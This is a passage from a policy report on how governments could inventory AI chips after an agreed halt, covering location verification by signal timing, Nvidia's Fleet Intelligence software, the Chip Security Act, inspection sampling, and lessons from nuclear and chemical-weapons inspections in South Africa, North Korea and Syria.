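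Epoch also has to allow for empty space, so it multiplies the reported capacity of Horinger's buildings by 76%, the share of racks said to be occupied in the surrounding district. The true share in a particular building could be quite different. Electricity use would not show how full a building is, because AI data centers typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average, and a low reading could mean idle chips or missing ones.

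Officials also can't check the sales records simply by adding up such estimates. When Epoch doesn't know which chips a site has, it infers the chip model from what the owner has been buying, and it takes those purchase figures from its own sales research. If the sales figures were wrong, the site estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

Estimates of power use based on cooling units are uncertain enough that a covert project could be hidden inside a declared site. At Colossus 2, 40,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 4% of the total and would draw about 34 megawatts, well within the margin of error. Images can lead inspectors to the building, but the inspectors would have to go inside to check whether those chips were on the list.

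## Whether chips already installed can report where they are

Inspectors would have fewer chips to check by hand if the chips could prove roughly where they were. Location verification is a way to do this, usually by timing a chip's replies to trusted servers. Because the chip replies directly, inspectors could also learn roughly where it is without tracing its resales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee in December 2026 that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China, but said it happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

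### How a delay becomes a distance

The basic check has three steps:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature came from that chip's key.

The owner can't prepare the reply in advance because the number is random. The delay then sets an upper limit on the distance, since no signal travels faster than light:

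maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum covers about 3,000 kilometers in that time, so the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. In optical fiber, light travels about a third more slowly, so the limit falls to 1,000 kilometers.

| Round trip | Limit at the speed of light in a vacuum | Limit in fiber |
|---|---|---|
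| 0.5 milliseconds | 75 km | 50 km |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | 3,000 km |

The fiber limit is safe only if the signal traveled entirely through ordinary fiber. A cheating owner could send it part of the way by radio, which travels at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, so an inspector who suspects cheating should use the vacuum limit.

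If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Shanghai, because a reply from about 3,800 kilometers away would take at least 25 milliseconds. The owner can delay replies to make a chip seem farther away, but making it seem closer would require copying the secret key to a machine nearer the server.

Network congestion can also make a chip seem farther away than it is. If it slows the reply from a chip in Kuala Lumpur to 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometers from the server, and the test can no longer rule out Shanghai. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, and servers in other cities can narrow the area further.

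The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, could make American companies use a check like this on exported chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, says that timing can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 kilometers). That limit is hard to meet if it has to hold against someone trying to cheat, because the whole exchange would have to take less than about 0.54 milliseconds, including the time the chip needs to sign, and the server would have to be nearby.

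A circle with a 50-mile radius covers nearly 8,000 square miles, enough to contain dozens of data centers in a place like northern Virginia. So the method is much better at showing that a chip hasn't left a country than at showing which building it is in. For an inventory, the owner would still have to name the building, and an inspector would have to check some of the answers.

### What the chip, the owner and the network must provide

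The chip needs a secret key that its owner can't copy. The chip's maker also needs a record that links the key to the serial number, so that officials can match replies to sales records. The key and the record would together defeat the trick that American prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case, since a dummy server with a copied label couldn't sign a reply.

The owner has to install the software, leave it running and let it contact the server. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, after someone blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. A customer that turns away inspectors can also refuse to install software. Some honest owners run "air-gapped" data centers, which they keep off the internet for security, so software there can't contact the server.

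The network needs trusted servers close enough to the chips for the distance limits to be useful. All of this is cheap compared with AI hardware. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds delay-based methods the most promising and estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It recommends combining the method with a chip registry.

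Many chips already in use could get a version of location reporting through a software update. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which customers install to monitor their chips, is the nearest thing to a working system. The table shows which chip generations it supports, according to Nvidia. "Attestation" is a cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration.

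| Chips | Works with Fleet Intelligence | Attestation in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere (such as the A100) | Not listed | No |
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

Hopper chips may do more than the table suggests, since the CAIS Action Fund says working prototypes of location verification exist on H100s. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported in December 2025 that Nvidia was exploring support for it on Ampere chips.

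The lack of attestation for older chips matters less because Blackwells already had nearly two-thirds of the combined computing power of Hoppers and Blackwells, according to Huang's sales figures for October 2025. That share doesn't count Hoppers sold to China.

Nvidia's software does not cover chips from Google, Amazon or Huawei. Google may not need it, since Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that the company already tracks the locations of its AI chips for security. Other governments would want to check Google's location records independently, and Huawei's chips would need equivalent software that the Chinese government accepted.

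### What Nvidia's software reads, and who must use it

Fleet Intelligence consists of a small program on each server, called an agent, and an online service that Nvidia runs. According to documentation Nvidia (2026) published with the code, the agent reads each AI chip's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory, errors and utilization. It also collects data on the server's processors, disks and network. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the agent as open-source and read-only, meaning it collects data but doesn't control the chip.

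The service estimates a chip's location from this data and from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* cites a Reuters report that the estimate is about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation, which can usually identify the country but not the building.

Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* says that a newly enrolled server should appear in the inventory one to five minutes after its agent starts. It is listed as "Unassigned" until the customer puts it in a group. The timing data might confirm which country the server was in, but a government that used these groups to learn which hall it was in would be relying on the customer's labels.

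The software was optional until November 30, 2026, when Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its AI chips would have to use it. It is still optional for other customers, including the American hyperscalers. The rule covers some of the smaller cloud companies whose chips are the least well documented. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reports that the system should let export officials audit these companies' chips.

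Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain exactly how it would check locations during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for refusing. Nvidia can threaten to stop future sales, but that threat won't persuade a customer that already has all the chips it wants.

Nvidia says the service monitors more than 100,000 chips so far, between 1% and 2% of the roughly 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells it had sold by October 2025. The service works at that scale, but nobody has tested it on millions of chips whose owners might want to falsify its data.

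### Whether Nvidia thinks tracking is feasible

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately called the bill's tracking measures feasible. He described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's account of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

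The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Former congressional staffers told Semafor that Nvidia itself said in 2025 that the tracking would need entirely new technology and would still be easy to spoof, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026).

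Foster and the staffers may both be right about what they heard, since they spoke to the company at different times and perhaps to different people. Nvidia now sells chips that work with a location service it built, so the claim that tracking needs entirely new technology is hard to defend. The warning about spoofing is more serious, because a halt between rivals would need a check that a government's engineers can't defeat, which is much harder to build than a rough check that catches careless smugglers.

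### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips to verify whether they have been illegally diverted. Timing checks, facility inspections or statements from the company could each satisfy the bill, and the department would decide which to require. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found in September that timing checks were the cheapest option.

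The bill would not require a way to switch chips off remotely. Companies would keep the location data and alert the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to the CAIS Action Fund. Officials would therefore need separate authority to collect the rest of the location data for a count after a halt.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the quoted text is clear about most of the dates:

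| Provision | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Basic security mechanism on covered chips | One year after the bill becomes law |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | One year after |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years after |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the department wants them | About four years after |

The May 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the first two. If the current version became law in December 2026, the basic requirement might not begin until December 2027.

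The requirement covers chips that are "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred", which seems to leave out most chips already installed. Suppose a company in Malaysia bought 1,000 chips in 2025. If it keeps using them in the same place, it appears to have no new duty. If it sells them to another Malaysian company or sends them to Indonesia after the requirement takes effect, the chips need a security mechanism. Honest resellers would therefore bring some older chips into the system, though smugglers would ignore the rule. Chips that American companies buy and keep in the United States, which are most of the world's stock, would stay outside it.

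Another clause would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every advanced chip exported. The record would be close to a chip registry for exports, and Rehman argues that keeping it should be compulsory because it would help verify a later treaty.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act are trying to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed versions of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November, senators were considering adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip-security bills. Rehman expected the final text in December. As of December 4, the Chip Security Act had support from both parties, but Congress had not passed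 it.

### Using it after a decision to halt

Owners with something to gain would probably enroll quickly. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a reseller of AI servers with customers in Malaysia said that if installing the software helped get approval for chips, "then, by all means, we're going to do it". During a halt, a government could let owners keep serving customers if they enrolled. Large operators already install software on thousands of servers at a time, so they might finish in days or weeks, though the service's capacity could slow them down.

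The replies would save inspectors a lot of work. If an owner declared 10,000 chips and 9,500 of them answered from the right region, inspectors could examine the other 500 and a random sample of the rest. Repeated checks could also reveal when someone moved chips to another country after the count. The software's readings might also help inspectors detect training, since power use can reveal when a company trains its models, as the CAIS Action Fund points out.

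A chip that doesn't report its location is much harder to interpret. It could be hidden, but it could also be switched off, disconnected from the internet, in a warehouse, broken or scrapped. Even if every owner had cooperated at the end of 2025, the 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents not yet in operation would not have reported. The hidden projects that a halt most needs to rule out have up to about 40,000 H100-equivalents, or at most 1% of that total.

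Officials could reduce the number of unexplained chips by requiring owners to list their offline chips and switch on a sample in front of an inspector. That would account for most of the chips that are offline for legitimate reasons. Officials would still have a list of serial numbers to investigate, but it would probably be shorter than without location verification. Location checks can help show that a declaration is correct. They provide little evidence that it includes every chip, because a state running a covert project would keep its hidden chips off the internet.

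Some owners would also refuse for reasons unrelated to hiding chips. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location reporting could give the US government a back door. A Chinese company might be unwilling, or forbidden, to send data about its servers to an American company during a crisis.

### How long stronger checks would take

Software that catches smugglers may not withstand a state that secretly tries to defeat it. If Anyone Builds It relies on a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues, which estimated that mechanisms strong enough to withstand such a state would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions could be ready in months. These mechanisms were meant to do more than verify location, by letting governments monitor chips without moving them into declared facilities.

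Governments would then have to deploy the mechanisms. Aarne and colleagues estimated that replacing old chips with new, secure ones might take four years. The website's estimate for modifying existing chips is shorter, at one to two years "if chips are already being tracked." Including development time, modifying them would take an estimated three to seven years if nobody starts before the halt.

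The condition about tracking is a serious problem for a count that starts after a decision to halt, because technicians can't modify a chip until someone has found it. Retrofitting could help governments keep track of chips after an inventory, but it couldn't replace the inventory.

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go further than the Chip Security Act by requiring a licence to operate advanced chips. Each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. He had already described time-limited licences in a 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. If chips stopped working when their licences ran out, governments would worry much less about chips that don't report their location, because a hidden chip would soon be useless unless its owner could get around the licence check. But chips sold without this check would keep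 working, so a count after a decision to halt would still have to find them.

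## Checking another government's declaration

Suppose a rival state declares 5 million AI chips after a halt but omits another 40,000, about as many as a hidden project would need to repeat Grok 4's training run within a year. (For simplicity, each chip here has the computing power of one H100.) Every entry in the declaration is true, and it covers 99.2% of the state's chips. Foreign inspectors would have to notice that some chips are missing, and the people best able to help them work for the government hiding those chips.

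### Inspecting a declared site

Inspectors would start with the sites on the list. The state would first submit the serial number, model and rack of every chip at a site, and the inspectors would then choose at random which ones to examine. A state that knew their choice in advance could move real chips into the racks they planned to check.

On arrival, inspectors would open the chosen servers, read the numbers on the chips themselves and switch the machines on. These checks would expose dummies like those alleged in the Supermicro case. Inspectors could also verify the identity of newer chips through the chips' secret keys.

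Before leaving, the inspectors would put tamper-evident seals on the racks. A broken seal would show that someone had opened a rack, though a seal can't prevent that. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks states' declarations of nuclear material in much the same way. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA's basic method is accountancy, in which inspectors check quantities against records, and "containment and surveillance" (mainly seals and cameras) supports it.

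Seals would suit a data center that had shut down better than one still serving customers, where technicians often have to open racks to replace broken parts. In a working data center, inspectors would need cameras, a log of repairs and fresh samples on later visits. If those visits came on unpredictable dates, the state would risk discovery whenever it moved chips out after the first inspection.

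### How many chips to check

The formula for auditing a registry applies here too. If 1% of the listed chips are absent or fake, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, and they work about as well on a list of 5 million chips as on a list of 100,000. But 1% of 5 million is 50,000 chips, which is more than the hidden project needs. Inspectors would need a larger sample to rule out smaller frauds.

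| False entries among 5 million | Share of the list | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 40,000 | 0.8% | 373 |
| 16,000 | 0.32% | 935 |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | about 15,000 |

A few dozen inspectors could probably do the first three in weeks if they spread the checks across many sites. Suppose the state had 100 sites of equal size and had replaced every chip at one of them with a dummy. Inspectors who examined every chip at five random sites would have only a 5% chance of finding the dummies. If they examined three chips at every site instead, they would be certain to find some.

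None of this would expose the state in the example, because every entry on its list is true. Inspectors could examine all 5 million declared chips and learn nothing about the 40,000 it left out.

### Starting from somebody else's list

Sampling becomes useful again if the inspectors draw from a list that the state did not write. Suppose chipmakers' and sellers' records showed all 5.04 million chips that went to the state. If inspectors picked about 375 serial numbers at random from those records and looked them up in the declaration, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the hidden chips. With the full records, a computer could check every serial number against the declaration and list all 40,000 hidden chips, so sampling would mainly help if companies or governments refused to hand over complete customer lists.

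Comparing the declaration with production records is probably the best single test of completeness, but it would work badly for smuggled chips, because the records place them in other countries. For chips made by the state's own companies, the government could edit both the production records and the declaration.

### Visiting places that are not on the list

A gap in the records may lead inspectors to a company or building they need to enter. The IAEA can conduct a special inspection when a state's information is inadequate. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) on North Korea, the agency must first consult the state and needs its agreement to visit additional locations. The agency's board can declare access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to allow it, but no one can force entry.

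A halt agreement would need a faster procedure because chips are portable. A hidden site with 5,000 chips would have 625 eight-chip servers, and ten crews could remove them all in a little over 30 hours if each server took a crew half an hour. Inspectors who arrived after that would find a hall with far more power and cooling than an ordinary warehouse needs, which would be suspicious but wouldn't prove that AI chips had been there. A right to enter within, say, 12 hours would be much more useful than one that began with weeks of consultation.

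States would resist such a right, especially at military bases, and inspectors would still need to know which building to enter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats inspections for hidden clusters only as a supplement to other methods, because inspectors would struggle to find a well-hidden site. In unclear cases, it suggests that the verifying side first ask for an explanation, then investigate a narrow question, and only later demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause of some clusters, or impose a partial penalty. That order reduces the risk of a crisis over a clerical error, but each step gives a cheater time to move chips.

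### Asking the people who would know

A covert project needs people to install servers, maintain the cooling and write the software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who built and ran the data centers. Any worker on a covert project could report the violation or contradict a colleague in an interview.

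The paper suggests regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, so that an employer can't easily cut off contact. Employees could also see some of their employer's claims in confidence. An engineer who had installed 600 servers in a building could then notice if that building was missing from the declaration. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards would encourage people to speak, although neither would fully protect someone in a country that treats disclosure as treason.

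Intelligence services can recruit sources or break into computer networks without the cooperation of the state being checked. According to the paper, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. Smaller countries might have to rely on the United States and China to watch each other. This could work reasonably well because each has a strong interest in catching the other. But a government may be unwilling to reveal how it knows about a hidden site, and others may not believe its accusation without that evidence.

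A state could limit all these risks by keeping its project small and choosing staff for their loyalty. As AI systems take over more engineering work, the state would need fewer people to train a model, though it would still need some to run the building.

### What two studies say about hidden chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper, draws on 18 expert interviews and had not gone through formal peer review. It describes six "largely independent" layers of verification, each meant to detect violations by itself if fully developed, so in principle a state would have to evade all six to hide a violation. Several of the layers would be of little help in finding hidden chips soon after a decision to halt.

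| Layer | How it would deal with hidden chips | Use in a late count |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips refuse to run without approval | Little, because chips already sold lack this lock |
| Network taps and other external sensors (two layers) | Locked server enclosures, and checks on where chips go from factory to scrap | Inspectors must first find the servers or reconstruct their history |
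| Whistleblower programs | Staff report a hidden site | Could start quickly |
| Interviews | Staff contradict each other or the declaration | Could start quickly |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacked records reveal a site | Already under way |

The paper says only that the locations and owners of "perhaps many" chips already sold could be verified retroactively. It also says that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, since a rational cheater will choose the method least likely to be caught. During a late count, that method would probably be hiding chips at an undeclared site, however good the checks at declared sites were.

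That leaves three layers that could start right away, but all of them depend on people, so they can fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 50% chance of missing a hidden site. If their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it 12.5% of the time. But if the state confined the secret to 50 carefully vetted officers, it would weaken all three layers at once, and the chance that they all miss the site could be much closer to 50%. Manufacturers' records are valuable partly because they don't depend on those officers' loyalty.

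Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar view of the timing in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led from the University of Oxford that shares one author with the RAND paper. They judge that states couldn't verify rules on data center computing if the rules were introduced today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Most of that effort would go into equipment for checking what known chips are doing, which is a different problem from finding unknown ones.

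Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions about the hidden chips. They assume developers can spread training over several data centers with little loss, so inspectors have to consider small sites as well as large ones. They think satellites and spies can reveal the "broad shape" of another state's activities, such as its investment in chips or power plants. A hidden stock of 40,000 chips out of 5 million is too small to show up in such broad evidence. They also list an "asymmetric burden of proof" among the difficulties of verifying negative claims. A state can prove that it has a chip by showing it to an inspector, but it can't prove in the same way that it has no others.

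No one has tried any of this on chips, but international inspectors have tried to reconstruct three weapons programs after the fact, each time starting from a declaration that might have been incomplete.

### South Africa opens its books

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA in September. It declared its enriched uranium and nuclear facilities, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to check whether the inventory was complete.

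South Africa's nuclear records were unusually good. Many went back to the mid-1970s, although the rules required keeping them for only five years, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). South Africa first offered the operating records of one closed enrichment plant. After the inspectors said that wasn't enough, they received the accounts of both enrichment plants, figures for past uranium imports, and the closed plant's electricity use since 1980.

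The inspectors then calculated how much uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, had entered each plant and how much had come out. The figures didn't balance at either plant. The inspectors thought poor measurement might explain this, since the closed plant's managers had seen little financial value in the leftover depleted uranium and had not measured it systematically. Records of electricity use and equipment supported the declared production. The inspectors also visited every location they asked to see, including an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert that the agency itself had identified.

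South Africa wanted to protect its foreign suppliers, so it did not show inspectors the shipping documents for some imported uranium. Even so, in September 1992, after about nine months of work, the IAEA reported "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

Six months later, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had secretly designed and built seven nuclear devices and had since destroyed them. The IAEA added nuclear weapons experts to its team and extended the investigation to the former weapons program (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, *Nuclear verification in South Africa*, 1995). South Africa had dismantled the program before it joined the treaty, so the announcement did not mean that the uranium inventory was wrong. But the government had let inspectors study its records for most of a year without telling them about the bombs. Von Baeckmann and colleagues, who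 had all worked for the agency, call the investigation complicated and say it needed extensive cooperation from the authorities.

### North Korea is caught but not counted

North Korea submitted its first declaration in May 1992. It listed a nearly finished plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel and said the plant had separated plutonium only once, in 1990.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. The composition of both depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so material from a single batch should match. By July, according to the IAEA, the plutonium matched neither the waste nor the declared history of the fuel. This suggested there was more plutonium somewhere, but the agency couldn't tell whether it was grams or kilograms.

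American satellite images showed two structures that were missing from the declaration and looked like nuclear waste stores. According to an account published by the United Nations, North Korea had tried to disguise them with trees and other camouflage. In September, inspectors briefly entered the visible part of one building and later learned that it also had an underground level. North Korea refused further access, arguing that the sites were military and that the IAEA was using another country's intelligence. The agency demanded a special inspection in February 1993. In March, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, and in April the agency's board found it in non-compliance.

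Inspectors noticed the false declaration within three months, less than the 120 days that the draft treaty on AI allows for an inventory, but they never found out how much was missing. In May 1994 North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of the reactor's history. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) reports that 17 rounds of technical talks brought no progress on the main issues. In 2000 the agency estimated that it would need three to four years to verify the original declaration, even if North Korea cooperated fully. At the end of 2002 North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors to leave.

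### Syria's list, under two governments

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. It declared 26 locations and, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed that all the declared chemicals removed from the country in 2014 had been destroyed.

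OPCW inspectors still doubted Syria's declaration because they kept finding gaps and contradictions in it. They recorded 26 issues from 2014 onward and had resolved only seven by March 2026. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says more than 100 further locations may have been involved. If all of them were, the original declaration covered about a fifth of the sites.

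After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors visit suspected sites, interview former weapons experts and take away boxes of documents. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several undeclared locations, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). UN News' *Syria* reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. In June, Syria added the munitions, a production facility and two storage facilities to its declaration.

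The inventory is unfinished. Seventy-five undeclared gas cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Fighting in the region forced the inspectors to leave Syria in March 2026. Land mines, damaged buildings and destroyed records have also slowed the search. In Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW says he doesn't expect a "100-percent accurate declaration", although his government wants one.

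### How chips differ from uranium and nerve gas

Inspectors caught North Korea because nuclear material carries physical evidence of its past, and the country's plutonium and waste did not match. Chips emit no radiation and leave no residue. An H100 used for six months on a banned training run looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. If the hidden chips never come near a declared site, inspectors have no comparable evidence.

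The paperwork for chips should be better than it was for South Africa's uranium. South Africa's gold mines also produced uranium, so no foreign supplier could say how much the country had. Chips have few makers and individual serial numbers, so inspectors could trace a discrepancy to particular orders instead of wondering, as they did in South Africa, whether it was a measurement error. This advantage is weakest for chips that China designs and makes itself.

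Speed matters more for finding chips than for finding weapons. A bomb or a store of plutonium can remain dangerous for decades, so it was still worth finding Syria's weapons after 13 years. Most AI chips from 2026 will have little value by 2039, and a covert project would cause harm long before then, since 40,000 chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in one year. Even an inventory as quick as South Africa's first, which took about a year from the inspection agreement to the report, would finish only when such a project did.

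### What cooperation changes

Syria is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because inspectors investigated the same weapons program under two governments. In more than ten years under Assad, they established that his declaration was unreliable but couldn't fill in what was missing. Under his successors, they found hidden munitions about 14 months after first visiting suspected sites.

The comparison with Syria and South Africa is only partly encouraging for a halt. Syria's new leaders had no reason to protect Assad's secrets, and exposing them helped to justify his overthrow. South Africa's government had already given up its nuclear weapons. Under a halt, inspectors would ask for records from the officials who had decided whether to hide the chips and who might still want to use them.

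A state that has decided to comply can make the work much faster by giving inspectors delivery records, electricity bills and the names of the people who installed the servers, and by letting them choose which buildings to visit. It can also preserve its records while negotiations continue. A United Nations (1996) document reports that four years after North Korea made its declaration, the country had still not agreed to the IAEA's proposals for preserving the information needed to check it. Evidence about chips could be destroyed faster, because deleting a company's inventory database would take much less time than unloading a reactor.

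An agreement could make honesty easier by letting states correct their declarations without penalty during the first few months. A government that found 20,000 smuggled chips in its country's data centers could then report them without appearing to confess to a violation. Syria corrected its declaration in June 2026 and regained its suspended rights in the OPCW in July, although its new government could blame the errors on the previous one.

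If a state refuses to cooperate, other governments can treat the refusal itself as a violation. The IAEA's board did this with North Korea in 1993, without waiting to find any hidden plutonium. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the possibility of a similar presumption for AI. This would give governments a reason to act against a state that kept inspectors out of a suspicious building, though they still wouldn't know whether it held 40,000 chips or none.
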